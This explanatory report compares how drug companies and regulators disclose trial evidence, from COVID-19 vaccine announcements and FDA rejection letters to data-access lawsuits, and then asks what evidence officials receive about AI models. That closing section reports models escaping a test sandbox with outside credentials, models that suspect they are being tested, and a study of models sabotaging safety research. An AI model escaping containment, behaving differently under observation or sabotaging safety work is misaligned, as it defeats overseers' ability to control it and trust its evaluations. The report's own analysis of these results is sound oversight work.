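The main US rule is Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2000. If a company tells analysts or investors something important that the public does not know, it must tell the public at the same time, or promptly if the disclosure was an accident. The rule does not require companies to publish trial results, but the big American stock exchanges expect listed companies to publish important news quickly, and executives who know an unpublished result generally can't trade the company's shares. A company that waits for a journal must also trust everyone who knows the result to keep it secret for weeks.

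The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation goes further by requiring a listed company to publish inside information (roughly, any precise, unpublished fact likely to move its share price significantly) "as soon as possible". The company may wait only if early publication would harm its legitimate interests, the delay would not mislead the public, and it can keep the information secret. Britain, which later kept its own version of the regulation, still applied the EU's in November 2020, so AstraZeneca had less freedom to wait than Pfizer and Moderna.

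Neither European nor US rules specify which statistics a company must include when it announces a trial result. The European regulation comes closest. It requires publication to allow "complete, correct and timely assessment of the information by the public" and bars companies from combining it with marketing, but it does not mention confidence intervals or case counts. In the United States, a company breaks the law if it makes a false statement or leaves out a fact needed to keep its statement from being misleading, but it has no general duty to publish every important detail. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that investors cannot sue over silence alone under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule.

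These rules protect investors, who don't need the same information as doctors and patients. A doctor would want to know how many of the cases were in people over 75, but that number may not affect the share price.

A company could publish a one-page table with its announcement and still follow all the rules. The table would give the number of cases in each group, the confidence interval, the dates when counting started and stopped, and the number of people excluded. The company's statisticians need most of this to calculate the headline percentage, so leaving it out saves little time. A full report takes longer because staff have to check many more tables. Oxford and AstraZeneca's paper in *The Lancet* appeared 15 days after their first announcement.

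### The argument over "science by press release"

The argument began six months before the efficacy results. On 18 May 2020 Moderna announced that its vaccine had produced neutralising antibodies, which stop the virus from infecting cells, in all eight participants for whom it had data. Its share price rose 29%, from $66.69 to $86.28 (Rubin, 2020, *‘Science by press release’*). That evening Moderna said it would sell about $1.25 billion of new shares.

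Peter Hotez, a vaccine researcher at Baylor College of Medicine, told Rubin that the release contained opinions and no data, and that the company was addressing its investors. Stéphane Bancel, Moderna's chief executive, said the company had held back the full data so that NIAID could publish them in a journal. But planning to publish in a journal was not a strong reason to hold back the data. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many leading journals follow, tells researchers that releasing urgent findings in a public health emergency will not count against them when they submit a paper.

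The trial's paper, published in July with data from 45 participants, confirmed the antibody result. But antibodies in eight people could not show that the vaccine prevented COVID-19. Evidence of that came four months later, from a trial of about 30,000 people.

Pfizer's efficacy announcement in November drew similar complaints. In *Disseminating Preliminary, Incomplete COVID-19 Vaccine Study Results by Press Release*, Michael Carome of the US consumer group Public Citizen called such releases "bad science". He pointed out that Pfizer had given no evidence on severe cases, hospital admissions or deaths, and urged people to temper their enthusiasm until FDA staff and the outside advisers had examined the trial.

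Four public health academics argued in The BMJ's *Covid-19 vaccines* (2020) that nobody should present a result as credible before other scientists can judge a complete account of the trial. They said early announcements could distort peer review and weaken trust in vaccines. Companies were also asking governments to order vaccines while the public had very little data. The academics wanted the World Health Organization (WHO) to help define what a company must publish before marketing a vaccine.

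There are good arguments against the demand that companies wait. The results could have leaked, and health services needed time to plan for vaccination during a winter wave of infections. Regulators still examined Pfizer's trial, as Carome wanted, before the public received the vaccine. Peer review would have been a weaker check than the FDA's review, because journal reviewers usually don't see patient-level data.

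These replies justify announcing early, but not leaving out the case counts. The reply about regulators also barely applies to investors, who traded immediately.

Executives' share sales made the critics more suspicious. Albert Bourla, Pfizer's chief executive, sold $5.6 million of shares on 9 November, the day of the announcement, according to The New Republic (2020). He used a 10b5-1 plan, which lets executives schedule sales in advance if they have no inside information when they set it up. Daniel Taylor, an accounting professor at the University of Pennsylvania, found that Bourla's plan was dated in August, one day before Pfizer published good early results. Pfizer replied that Bourla had scheduled the sales in February and only re-authorised them in August. It said the sales went through on 9 November because the share price had reached the plan's target for the first time.

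The target price makes the date of the sale less suspicious, since good news was bound to trigger it. It also means that Bourla gained immediately from the announcement. Taylor mainly objected to when executives set up or changed their plans. In 2022 the SEC responded to such concerns by requiring executives to wait at least 90 days after either step before the first sale.

Moderna's managers sold much more, over $350 million in 2020 according to Travis Whitfill, a venture capitalist and researcher at Yale. Whitfill told The New Republic that the sales were "a definite sign" that the managers did not believe in the vaccine's long-term value. That inference was too strong, because people with most of their wealth in one company have reason to sell some of it whatever they think of its product. Moderna said its executives had made their plans to sell without inside knowledge and had agreed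 not to start new plans before it applied for a licence. The sales show that executives had a financial interest in good news, but they are not evidence that the news was wrong. The FDA's review supported both companies' headline figures.

### What companies leave out after a rejection

Three successful vaccines are a small and unusual sample. Drugs that the FDA declined to approve provide better evidence of how candid companies are. The FDA sends the company a "complete response letter" that lists the drug's deficiencies. For decades the agency kept most of these letters confidential, so the public depended on the company's account.

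Peter Lurie, then an associate commissioner at the FDA, and five colleagues had access to the agency's rejection letters. In a study published in *The BMJ* in 2015, they examined the 61 applications that had received a first rejection letter from the FDA's drug centre between August 2008 and June 2013. They split each letter and the company's press release into separate statements, sorted these into 64 topics, and checked which of the FDA's statements matched one in the release.

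| Content of the FDA's letters | Number in the letters | Matched in a press release |
|---|---|---|
| All statements | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Statements about efficacy | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters asking for a new trial of safety or efficacy | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting more deaths among treated patients | 7 | 1 (14%) |

RAPS reported the figures in the first three rows, and Fierce Biotech's *Turns out drugmakers don't tell the whole truth about FDA rejections* covered the requests for new trials. According to The Rheumatologist, companies issued no press release for 11 of the 61 letters. Of the 50 releases they did issue, 13, or about a quarter, matched nothing in the letter.

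The 14% figure probably makes companies look worse than they were. It counts every statement equally, and the average letter contained 11, some much less important than others. The requests for new trials are a better test, because a new trial can delay a drug for years. Companies left out 13 of those 32 requests. Their failure to mention deaths is the hardest omission to defend, although it involves only six letters.

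Lurie described the releases as typically accurate but incomplete, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2015). The FDA went further ten years later, citing the study as evidence that companies "often misrepresent" the agency's reasons. The study is much better evidence of omission than of false statements. An obvious limitation is that FDA staff judged whether the releases matched the letters, and outsiders could not read the letters to check.

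The researchers found no type of drug for which companies were clearly more open. Figures reprinted by Pink Sheet show at least one match for 68% of the drugs that the FDA later approved and 56% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A later FDA study suggests that disclosure law leads companies to disclose more rejections. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, examined rejections at an earlier stage, when the FDA finds an application too incomplete to review. Companies disclosed only 16 of 103 such letters from 2008 to 2017, and 35 of the 644 reasons the FDA gave for refusing. Companies with shares on US markets disclosed 14 of their 42 letters, while private companies disclosed 1 of 35.

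Small companies also disclosed more often than large ones (11 of 51 letters against 5 of 51). The gap may be due to chance, but the law would lead us to expect it. One rejected drug can ruin a small company's share price but barely affect a large company's. The large company therefore has less of a duty to disclose the rejection, even though patients waiting for the drug need the information just as much.

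Announcements of positive research can also leave out information. *Quality of Pharmaceutical Industry Press Releases Based on Original Research* (Kuriya, Schneid and Bell, 2008) reviewed 235 releases from the ten top-selling drug companies in 2005 and found that 21% were not explicit about where the data came from.

### What has publishing the letters changed?

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters and called this "radical transparency". But *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) reports that the letters were already public and that all of them concerned products the agency had since approved.

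The larger change came on 4 September 2025, when the FDA released 89 previously unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications. It left the companies' names in and promised to publish new letters promptly. Wicks and Butler found that the criticisms of trials and statistics were mostly readable, but that the FDA had blacked out most of the passages on manufacturing quality. It had also withheld information about manufacturing quality when it reviewed Pfizer's vaccine.

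Companies now had to expect that investors would compare their statements with the FDA's letters. The law firm Debevoise warned clients in *FDA's Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters ("CRLs")* (2026) that shareholders might cite any discrepancy in a lawsuit. Publishing the letters gives companies a strong incentive to be candid, because a half-truth is hard to prove while the letter stays secret.

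Nobody seems to have measured whether companies have become more open since the FDA began releasing its rejection letters. Despite its title, BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* reports that one interviewee had not seen a formal quantitative analysis. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026) does not provide one either. Its figures on deaths and requests for new trials come from Lurie's 2015 study, but the article wrongly attributes them to the letters released in 2025. Someone could measure the change by repeating Lurie's comparison using the new letters.

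In April 2026 a law firm acting for an unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA to involve companies more when it publishes rejection letters and to remove all their confidential information. The agency then paused its prompt release of the letters. Capricor, whose treatment for a muscle-wasting disease the FDA had rejected, had already complained that the agency published its letter without warning and had misinterpreted its efficacy data. A rejection letter gives the FDA's side of a scientific disagreement, which may be wrong.

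Some lawyers think the FDA acted illegally by publishing letters about unapproved drugs. Eva Temkin of Arnold & Porter argued that doing so breaks the agency's own regulations, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Expert*. RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* reported that the FDA has planned a new rule to allow publication.

Accounts of the pause differ. IntuitionLabs (2026), a software company, wrote that the FDA resumed publication on 10 July with 14 more letters. But in late October, Life Science Leader was still asking in *An Incomplete Response* whether the agency would finish what it had started. Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, described the disclosures as apparently paused in November. The FDA may have published one more batch and then stopped again.

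Even a permanent policy of publishing rejection letters would do little about announcements like those of November 2020. The FDA writes these letters at the end of its review, often long after the company has announced the trial's result, and writes none for products it approves on the first attempt.

### How an accurate figure can mislead

Omission is the most common problem in these cases, but a company can also give a misleading impression through its choice of endpoint or by reporting a trial that stopped early, as two other pandemic announcements show.

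In January 2021 the Butantan Institute, a public research centre in São Paulo, announced that the Chinese company Sinovac's vaccine, CoronaVac, was 78% effective against mild COVID-19. Five days later it gave the overall efficacy as just over 50%. The first figure was calculated correctly but covered only illnesses that needed medical care, of which there were 7 in the vaccine group and 31 in the placebo group. The trial's main endpoint also included people who had symptoms but needed no care, which raised the totals to 85 and 167. Efficacy against the very mild cases that needed no care was about 43%.

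The 78% figure is useful to someone planning for demand on clinics. But Butantan had chosen the broader endpoint in advance, and its 50% figure is the fairer comparison with Pfizer's 95%, because Pfizer also counted people with a single mild symptom and a positive test. Butantan was not a listed company, so disclosure law can't explain why it published the more flattering number first. The governor of São Paulo had staked a lot on the vaccine, and political pressure may have had a similar effect to pressure from investors.

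On 1 October 2021, the drug company Merck announced that its antiviral pill, molnupiravir, roughly halved the risk of hospital admission or death in people with COVID-19. Merck had stopped recruiting early on the advice of the trial's monitoring board. By late November, it had results for everyone who had enrolled, and the reduction was 30%.

| | Molnupiravir | Placebo | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
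| Interim analysis | 28 of 385 (7.3%) | 53 of 377 (14.1%) | 48% |
| All participants | 48 of 709 (6.8%) | 68 of 699 (9.7%) | 30% |
| Participants added after the interim analysis | 20 of 324 (6.2%) | 15 of 322 (4.7%) | none |

The bottom row is the second row minus the first. The later participants did slightly worse on the drug than on the placebo, though a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

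Stopping a trial early tends to exaggerate the benefit. Suppose several trials test a drug that truly lowers risk by 30%. At an interim analysis, luck will make the estimate too high in some trials and too low in others. The trials with high estimates are more likely to stop and make the news, while the others continue to collect data. So an interim result that was good enough to stop a trial is more likely to be too high than too low, even if everyone followed the plan.

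The COVID-19 vaccines' interim results barely changed, mainly because the cases were split so unevenly between the vaccine and placebo groups. Moderna's interim analysis had 95 cases, with 5 in the vaccine group and 90 in the placebo group. Merck's had nearly as many events, 81 hospital admissions or deaths, but 28 were in the treatment group and 53 in the placebo group, so chance could have affected the result much more.

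Britain's MHRA authorised molnupiravir on 4 November, three weeks before the 30% figure was released. The FDA's advisers met after that release and recommended the pill by 13 votes to 10.

The headline figure for Moderna's influenza vaccine held up in the FDA's review. The company reported a relative efficacy of 26.6% in adults aged 50 and over. "Relative" means compared with an existing flu vaccine, not a placebo, so the figure isn't comparable with the 95% for COVID-19. About 2.1% of people who had the new vaccine caught flu, against 2.7% of those who had the standard one, or roughly six fewer illnesses per 1,000 people, according to NEJM's *Two Things Can Be True* (2026). Paul Sax, the doctor who wrote the article, found this disappointing for a vaccine that gave 23% of recipients chills.

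FDA staff agreed that the trial had met all its criteria for success and found no major deficiencies in the evidence of effectiveness, as Fierce Biotech reported. But the FDA (2026) briefing document also listed what the trial had not established:

- The efficacy data came from a single flu season.
- The trial had not established efficacy in very frail older people or those with weakened immune systems, who are at the highest risk.
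- Among people aged 75 and over, the estimate was 25.3%, but with an interval from −10.4% to 49.5%.
- Against one of the three types of flu, there were only 25 cases in one group and 35 in the other, so the interval again included zero.
- There were no data on giving the vaccine alongside those for COVID-19 and other diseases.

Few of these limits would surprise a reader of the FDA's 2020 reviews. *FDA Files Concerns Over Missing Data for Moderna's mRNA Flu Shot* (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026) described them as concerns over missing data but also noted that the agency had found no major deficiencies.

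Moderna tested its vaccine against a standard-dose flu vaccine, although US health officials prefer stronger ones for people aged 65 and over. Before the trial, the FDA had called the standard dose "acceptable" but recommended a stronger vaccine for that age group. In February 2026 it refused to review the application because of the comparison vaccine, then reversed its decision about two weeks later. An infectious disease specialist argued in CIDRAP's *The FDA refused to review a flu vaccine, contrary to evidence* that the refusal was inconsistent, since a leading high-dose vaccine had won its licence by outperforming a standard dose, with a relative efficacy of 24.2%.

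That is a good argument for reviewing the trial, but it does not show that Moderna's vaccine prevents more illness in older people than the high-dose one, because the 24.2% and the 26.6% come from different trials in different flu seasons. Moderna compared its vaccine with a high-dose one in a second trial of people aged 65 and over, and Moderna's produced higher antibody levels. Antibody levels are only indirect evidence of protection, so Moderna proposed a form of approval for this age group that would require another trial to confirm the benefit. On 18 June the FDA's advisers voted 9 to 0 that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks (BioPharm International, *FDA Advisory Panel Votes 9-0 in Favor of Moderna's mRNA Flu Vaccine*, 2026). It was the first new vaccine application they had reviewed since 2023 (Kim, *Key FDA committee unanimously recommends its first vaccine since 2023*, 2026).

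## What could regulators miss, and could anyone else check the data?

FDA staff had Pfizer's datasets, which the company and its contractors had compiled from records made at the trial sites. Reanalyzing the datasets is a good way to check the company's calculations, but it does little to show whether the sites recorded every case. If a nurse never swabbed a participant whose cough was caused by COVID-19, the dataset contains no positive test, and a statistician who reruns the analysis will miss the case just as the company did.

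### What inspectors checked

Inspectors are the main check on how trial data are recorded. They visit a trial site, pull participants' files and look for gaps and contradictions. The FDA inspected nine of the 153 sites in Pfizer's trial (6%), according to Chun (2021), *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Discipline Review Memo*. It visited six before authorising the vaccine in December 2020 and three more before extending the authorisation to children aged 12 to 15. It considered only the 131 American sites because of pandemic travel restrictions. Inspectors reported no significant problems at any of the nine. Ravenell (2022), *Bioresearch Monitoring Final Discipline Review*, reported similar findings for three American investigators whom the FDA inspected for a later application, though some may have worked at the same nine sites.

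The inspections were narrower than these verdicts suggest. Chun noted that the work on data integrity and verification was "limited" because the trial was still running and the FDA did not yet have the data needed for comparison. The FDA's *Establishment Inspection Report* (2020) describes an inspection of a site in Norfolk, Nebraska. The inspectors arrived on 9 November, the day of Pfizer's first announcement, and audited the records of 55 of the site's 216 participants over five days. They checked consent forms, adverse events and the handling of the injections. They did not verify the data behind the efficacy result, because nobody had given them a listing of Pfizer's trial data to compare with the clinic's records.

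The inspectors did find small lapses. A second FDA *Establishment Inspection Report* (2020) covers a site in Hialeah, Florida, where they reviewed 127 of 611 participants. One person with symptoms never had the required illness visit, and two others had the visit but no swab. Staff took at least four days to contact 12 people who had reported symptoms in their electronic diaries. Such a delay could cause the trial to miss a case, because a swab taken too late did not count.

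As with the unconfirmed illnesses, lost cases have little effect on an efficacy figure if both groups lose the same share. Staff who don't know who received the vaccine should miss cases at about the same rate in both groups, so blinding, if maintained, protects the result from a lot of sloppy work.

### The Ventavia allegations

In November 2021 The BMJ published Thacker's *Researcher blows the whistle on data integrity issues in Pfizer’s vaccine trial*, which reported allegations by Brook Jackson. She had spent two weeks in September 2020 as a regional director at Ventavia, a contractor that ran three of the trial's sites in Texas. Jackson said that Ventavia had falsified data, unblinded participants, used poorly trained vaccinators and been slow to follow up adverse events.

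Jackson supplied documents, photographs and recordings. In an internal list from August 2020, a Ventavia executive named three staff members to speak to about an "e-diary issue/falsifying data". Jackson said that printouts showing who had received the vaccine had been left in participants' charts, where blinded staff could read them. In September, with about 1,000 people already enrolled, Ventavia changed its checklists so that staff would remove the printouts. Another contractor complained that more than 100 data queries had gone unanswered for over three days, though answers were due within 24 hours. Two other former employees confirmed broad parts of Jackson's account. One said that Ventavia sometimes had too few staff to swab everyone with symptoms.

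Jackson complained to the FDA on 25 September 2020, and Ventavia fired her that afternoon. An FDA inspector called her a few days later, but none of the agency's nine inspections covered a Ventavia site. That omission is the hardest part of the episode to defend, because the FDA had a specific complaint from a trained auditor several weeks before its inspectors went to Nebraska and Florida.

The BMJ's *Responses to BMJ investigation* gives the replies. Pfizer said it had received an anonymous complaint about Ventavia in September 2020, had corrected problems where necessary, and had found nothing that would invalidate the data. It did not answer when asked whether its analyses included Ventavia's participants. The FDA declined to discuss an ongoing matter but said it had "full confidence" in the data. Ventavia told other news outlets that Jackson had not worked on the trial. The BMJ said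 her documents showed this was untrue.

When Jackson complained, Ventavia had enrolled just over 1,000 people, about 2% of the trial's eventual 44,000. Demasi reports in *Fresh doubts over data integrity in Pfizer mRNA trial* that Australia's medicines regulator used that percentage when it concluded that the overall results were probably unaffected. Demasi objected that the figure dated from September 2020, when Ventavia was still recruiting. Neither Ventavia nor Pfizer has disclosed the final total.

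Even under very pessimistic assumptions, hidden cases at Ventavia could account for only a small part of the measured efficacy. Suppose Ventavia vaccinated 500 people, the vaccine did nothing for them, and staff hid every case. At the placebo group's rate of one case in 108 people, there would be about five hidden cases. Adding them changes the split from 8 against 162 to 13 against 162, and efficacy falls from 95% to 92%. With 1,500 people instead of 500, efficacy would be about 86%. Science-Based Medicine's *What the heck happened to the BMJ* complained that anti-vaccine activists were using the BMJ article to discredit the whole trial, and these figures support that complaint as far as efficacy is concerned. But one or two unrecorded events can matter when assessing rare side effects.

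Thacker also mentioned that, according to the FDA in August 2021, 477 people with suspected COVID-19 across the whole trial were not swabbed. This suggests that most of the 3,410 "suspected but unconfirmed" cases in the earlier dispute were tested, though the two counts may cover different periods.

### Harms too rare for the trial

Even with perfect records, Pfizer's trial was too small to reliably detect some rare side effects. About 21,800 people received the vaccine. If a side effect occurs in one person in 50,000, the expected number of cases in the trial is 21,800 ÷ 50,000, or about 0.44. The chance of seeing none is e^−0.44, or about 65%.

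| True frequency of the harm | Expected cases among 21,800 vaccinated people | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 22 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.2 | 89% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.44 | 35% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 2% |

One case of an illness in the vaccine group would not show that the vaccine caused it, since most illnesses also occur in unvaccinated people. Five cases in the vaccine group and none in the placebo group would suggest that it did. To expect five cases of a harm that affects one in 50,000 people, a company would have to vaccinate 250,000 people and give a placebo to another 250,000. Yet if 100 million people then took the vaccine, about 2,000 would suffer the harm.

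If none of the 21,800 vaccinated people in a trial experience a particular harm, the trial can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates of that harm above about one in 7,300.

The important rare harms emerged after vaccination campaigns had begun. In July 2021, seven months after the first authorisation, FDA staff asked Pfizer to add myocarditis and pericarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle and of the sac around it) to its safety-monitoring plan, according to the agency's *BioNTech Manufacturing GmbH’s COMIRNATY BLA Documentation Review Memo* (2021). The review *COVID-19 Vaccines: Current Conditions and Future Prospects* reports that the United States paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six people developed rare blood clots.

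Slow-developing harms posed a separate problem, because the trials soon lost their comparison groups. The BMJ reported that by 13 April 2021 Moderna had offered its vaccine to every placebo recipient, and 98% of them had taken it. Steven Goodman of Stanford University had proposed to the FDA that each group receive the other injection without learning which came first, so that everyone would get the vaccine and the trial would stay blind. The companies called the idea "onerous", and it never happened.

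Regulators relied on later studies to fill these gaps. The EMA required 13 from Pfizer and BioNTech and eight from Moderna. In late 2021, Prugger, Spelsberg and colleagues looked for these studies and found a protocol or summary for only ten of the 21, as they report in *Evaluating covid-19 vaccine efficacy and safety in the post-authorisation phase*.

### What outsiders could see

The EMA and Health Canada were more open with outsiders than the FDA was, although the FDA held more data. They published thousands of pages of trial documents, including clinical study reports, which readers can use to check whether a company changed its endpoints or left out an unfavorable result. They redacted the early versions heavily, partly to protect the blinding, and began releasing fuller ones in September 2021. The FDA and the MHRA did not release trial documents on their own initiative.

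In a January 2022 BMJ editorial, *Covid-19 vaccines and treatments*, Doshi, Godlee and Abbasi (2022) called for companies to release anonymised patient-level data as soon as anyone announces a result or uses it to justify a decision. Pfizer had indicated that it would not consider requests for such data until May 2025. The editors pointed to Tamiflu, an influenza drug on which governments had spent billions before it emerged that no one had shown it to reduce complications, hospital admissions or deaths. Academics who asked for its trial data had been refused. The editors also wrote that the EMA and Health Canada "do not receive or analyse" patient-level datasets, which fits the EMA's own account of its normal practice.

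The main fight over access to the data took place in a Texas court. In August 2021, just after the FDA fully approved Pfizer's vaccine, Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency, a group whose members include Doshi, requested the licensing file. The FDA offered to release 500 pages a month, and at that rate the whole file would have taken 75 years. The agency estimated that each page took eight minutes to process, according to *Federal Judge Tells FDA it Must Make Public 55,000 Pages a Month*.

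The FDA estimated that 500 pages would take 67 hours of work, less than half of one employee's month. In January 2022, Judge Mark Pittman rejected the FDA's offer and ordered it to release 55,000 pages a month. At that rate, the agency would need roughly 46 full-time staff and would finish the expected 450,000 pages in about eight months. The two sides later agreed to change the rate, as the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas (2023) noted in a second case.

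The second case concerned the files for Moderna's vaccine and for Pfizer's in 12- to 15-year-olds. The FDA proposed releasing them over at least 23.5 years, but Pittman set a deadline of 30 June 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Pub. Health & Med. Pros. for Transparency v. FDA* (2023).

Even then, the public did not have the file on Pfizer's emergency authorisation. In an *Opinion and Order* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, Judge Pittman wrote that the FDA should have produced the file months earlier and that he was "exhausted" by its attempts to pause the release. He ordered the FDA to hand it over by the end of June 2025.

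### A test with public tables

The best-known attempt by outsiders to examine the trials' safety results without patient-level data is *Serious adverse events of special interest following mRNA COVID-19 vaccination in randomized trials in adults*, which Joseph Fraiman, Doshi and five colleagues published in *Vaccine* in 2022. They took public tables of serious adverse events from the Pfizer and Moderna trials. Clinicians on the team then marked the events that matched a list of conditions to watch for, which vaccine safety experts had drawn up earlier in the pandemic. The clinicians could not see which group each event came from.

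| Trial | Listed serious events, vaccine | Listed serious events, placebo | Excess per 10,000 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | 52 | 33 | 10.1 | −0.4 to 20.6 |
| Moderna | 87 | 64 | 15.1 | −3.6 to 33.8 |
| Both | 139 | 97 | 12.5 | 2.1 to 22.9 |

The combined excess is about one event for every 800 people vaccinated, which would be serious if real. But the tables listed totals of events without showing which events happened to the same person. Someone who was hospitalized with several related problems could be counted several times, and a few such patients in one group can create a misleading difference between the groups. Fraiman and colleagues widened their intervals to allow for this, but without the participants' records they could only approximate the adjustment. The FDA had counted people instead, and found serious events in 0.6% of Pfizer's vaccine group and 0.5%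 of its placebo group.

Critics raised that problem and two others. The list of conditions is broad, so the result can depend on whether a borderline diagnosis counts. Fraiman and colleagues also compared the excess in Pfizer's trial with the 2.3 COVID-19 hospital admissions that the vaccine prevented per 10,000 people, and suggested that the harm was larger. That comparison is weak because the trial measured the benefit over about two months, whereas people stayed exposed to the virus for much longer, and because a "serious event" can be much milder than a severe case of COVID-19.

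The critics are more convincing about what the numbers prove. An excess of one in 800 means 1,250 extra events for every million people vaccinated, which safety monitoring ought to detect, though less easily if the events are spread over many common illnesses. But Fraiman and colleagues were right to ask for the patient-level data. Anyone who had them could have taken an afternoon to count the people who had events, instead of the events themselves.

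### The case against open release

The most obvious objection to releasing participants' data is privacy. Even with names removed, a participant's age, clinic, injection date and unusual diagnosis may together identify them to a neighbour or an employer. Staff have to find and black out such details, which is part of why the FDA's releases were slow.

Misuse of the data is also a reasonable worry, since someone could pick out a few of the chance imbalances that any large trial contains and present them as harms. Aaron Siri, the lawyer who brought the Texas cases, has represented prominent anti-vaccine activists, according to KFF Health News' *RFK Jr.’s Purge of FOIA Staff at FDA*. But keeping the data secret makes the activists' claims as hard to refute as to prove.

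Releasing the records leaves the FDA with less capacity for other people's requests. The Department of Justice's *Wright v. HHS* (2025) summarises a case in which the FDA had to process about 5.7 million pages of vaccine records, at 90,000 to 180,000 pages a month. The court accepted that the Texas orders had imposed "an extraordinary workload" on an agency that was also losing staff. KFF Health News reported that when the government cut the FDA's records staff, it spared those working on the vaccine lawsuits.

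These objections apply more strongly to posting everything online than to giving qualified researchers access through a secure system, with a published plan for their analysis. Secure access works only if someone other than the company decides who gets it, and it also depends on what data the system contains. The US National Institutes of Health built a portal for its trial of the COVID-19 drug remdesivir, but Doshi and colleagues found that the portal's main dataset covered only a small part of the planned analyses.

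### Access in 2026

Researchers can now see much more than they could in 2020. The FDA's *Biologics Electronic Reading Room (eFOIA)* links to public collections of records on Pfizer's vaccine, its use in 12- to 15-year-olds, and Moderna's vaccine. The collections include .xpt files, a format companies use to send datasets to the agency, so they probably contain at least some patient-level data. The FDA does not describe the contents on the page, and a newcomer would need time and statistical software to find the right file. If Pfizer has kept to the date it gave, researchers have also been able to apply to the company directly for data since May 2025.

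AstraZeneca's trials caused the most argument but remain harder to check. The FDA never authorised the vaccine and has no equivalent collection for it. Researchers can read the published study reports or ask AstraZeneca for data, but the company warned in 2021 that a request could take up to a year.

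## What evidence about AI models do officials receive?

An official usually starts with two documents from the developer, a launch post and a system card, and sometimes also has findings from an external evaluator. AI developers do not routinely publish anything like the trial records that researchers can now download for Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines. For an AI model, the equivalent would mainly be transcripts, which record step by step what a tester asked the model and what it wrote and did.

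### What came with Claude Mythos 5.2

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, together with Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. The launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), begins with achievements, such as solving two problems in the physics of black holes and formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. It then turns to speed and price, and its section on safety comes after those on performance and science.

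The system card is a better source because developers use it to report test results, including some unflattering ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in one set of tests, which Anthropic ran without its usual additional safeguards. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity tests.

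Three outside organisations tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). They were Frontier Design, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, part of the British government) and METR (a Californian non-profit that measures what AI models can do).

External evaluators' findings often reach officials inside the developer's own document. METR's statement on Mythos 5.2 is a section of Anthropic's card. OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 includes sections on tests by AISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and a company called Irregular. The developer decides how much space to give these findings. In the executive summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic gave external testing of the model's AI research abilities one sentence, describing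 the findings only as "consistent with this determination".

Evaluators sometimes publish their own accounts. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI gave four models the role of research assistant in a simulated AI company and tested whether they would sabotage safety research. One of them, Claude Opus 4.1, had been on sale for about eight months when the paper came out, so the paper was of little use to anyone deciding how to respond to that model's release.

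### Who could contradict Anthropic?

The table sorts the main safety claims Anthropic made about Mythos 5.2. Whoever runs a test normally has its transcripts, and others see them only if the tester shares them.

| Claim | Who ran the test | Who would have the transcripts | Who could contradict the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rarely breaks out of a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) | Anthropic | Anthropic | Outsiders could build a similar test but not re-mark this one |
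| It is below the threshold for help with novel biological weapons | Expert teams used the model and graders scored their work | Anthropic, and each team for its own sessions | The experts and graders, in part |
| It does not double the pace of Anthropic's research | Anthropic; METR tested an early version | Anthropic, and METR for its own tests | METR, in part |
| It cannot run novel cyberattacks entirely by itself | Mainly Anthropic | Anthropic | Evaluators with access to the model without its safeguards |
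| Fable's safeguards are as robust as the previous version's | Anthropic | Anthropic | Any user who gets past them |
| The overall risk from misalignment is low | Anthropic, drawing on many sources | Anthropic for most of them | Nobody outside has all the evidence |

The claim about safeguards is the easiest for outsiders to disprove, because anyone can use Fable and try to get past them. The claim about overall risk matters most and is the hardest to check. Anthropic based it on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, research into the model's inner workings, and external testing, which was the only evidence outsiders supplied.

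The sandbox result shows what an official could learn from transcripts. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Chance cannot explain a fall that large. (It could easily explain the gap between 3.1% and the 3.3% for Opus 5.5.)

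But the new models also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The lower escape rate may mean that Mythos 5.2 behaves better, or that it recognises tests more often. Comparing the escape rate in runs where the model voiced suspicion with the rate in the other runs could help show which. An official who has only the 3.1% figure can't make that comparison. With the transcripts, a small team could also read every escape, since 3.1% of 1,800 is about 56.

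In the biological tests, graders estimated that reproducing the expert teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a newsletter commentary on the card, agreed that the model was below the threshold but asked what result would have put it above. Without a number set in advance, like the FDA's 50% threshold for vaccines, an official can read all of Anthropic's results and still not know whether its conclusion follows from them.

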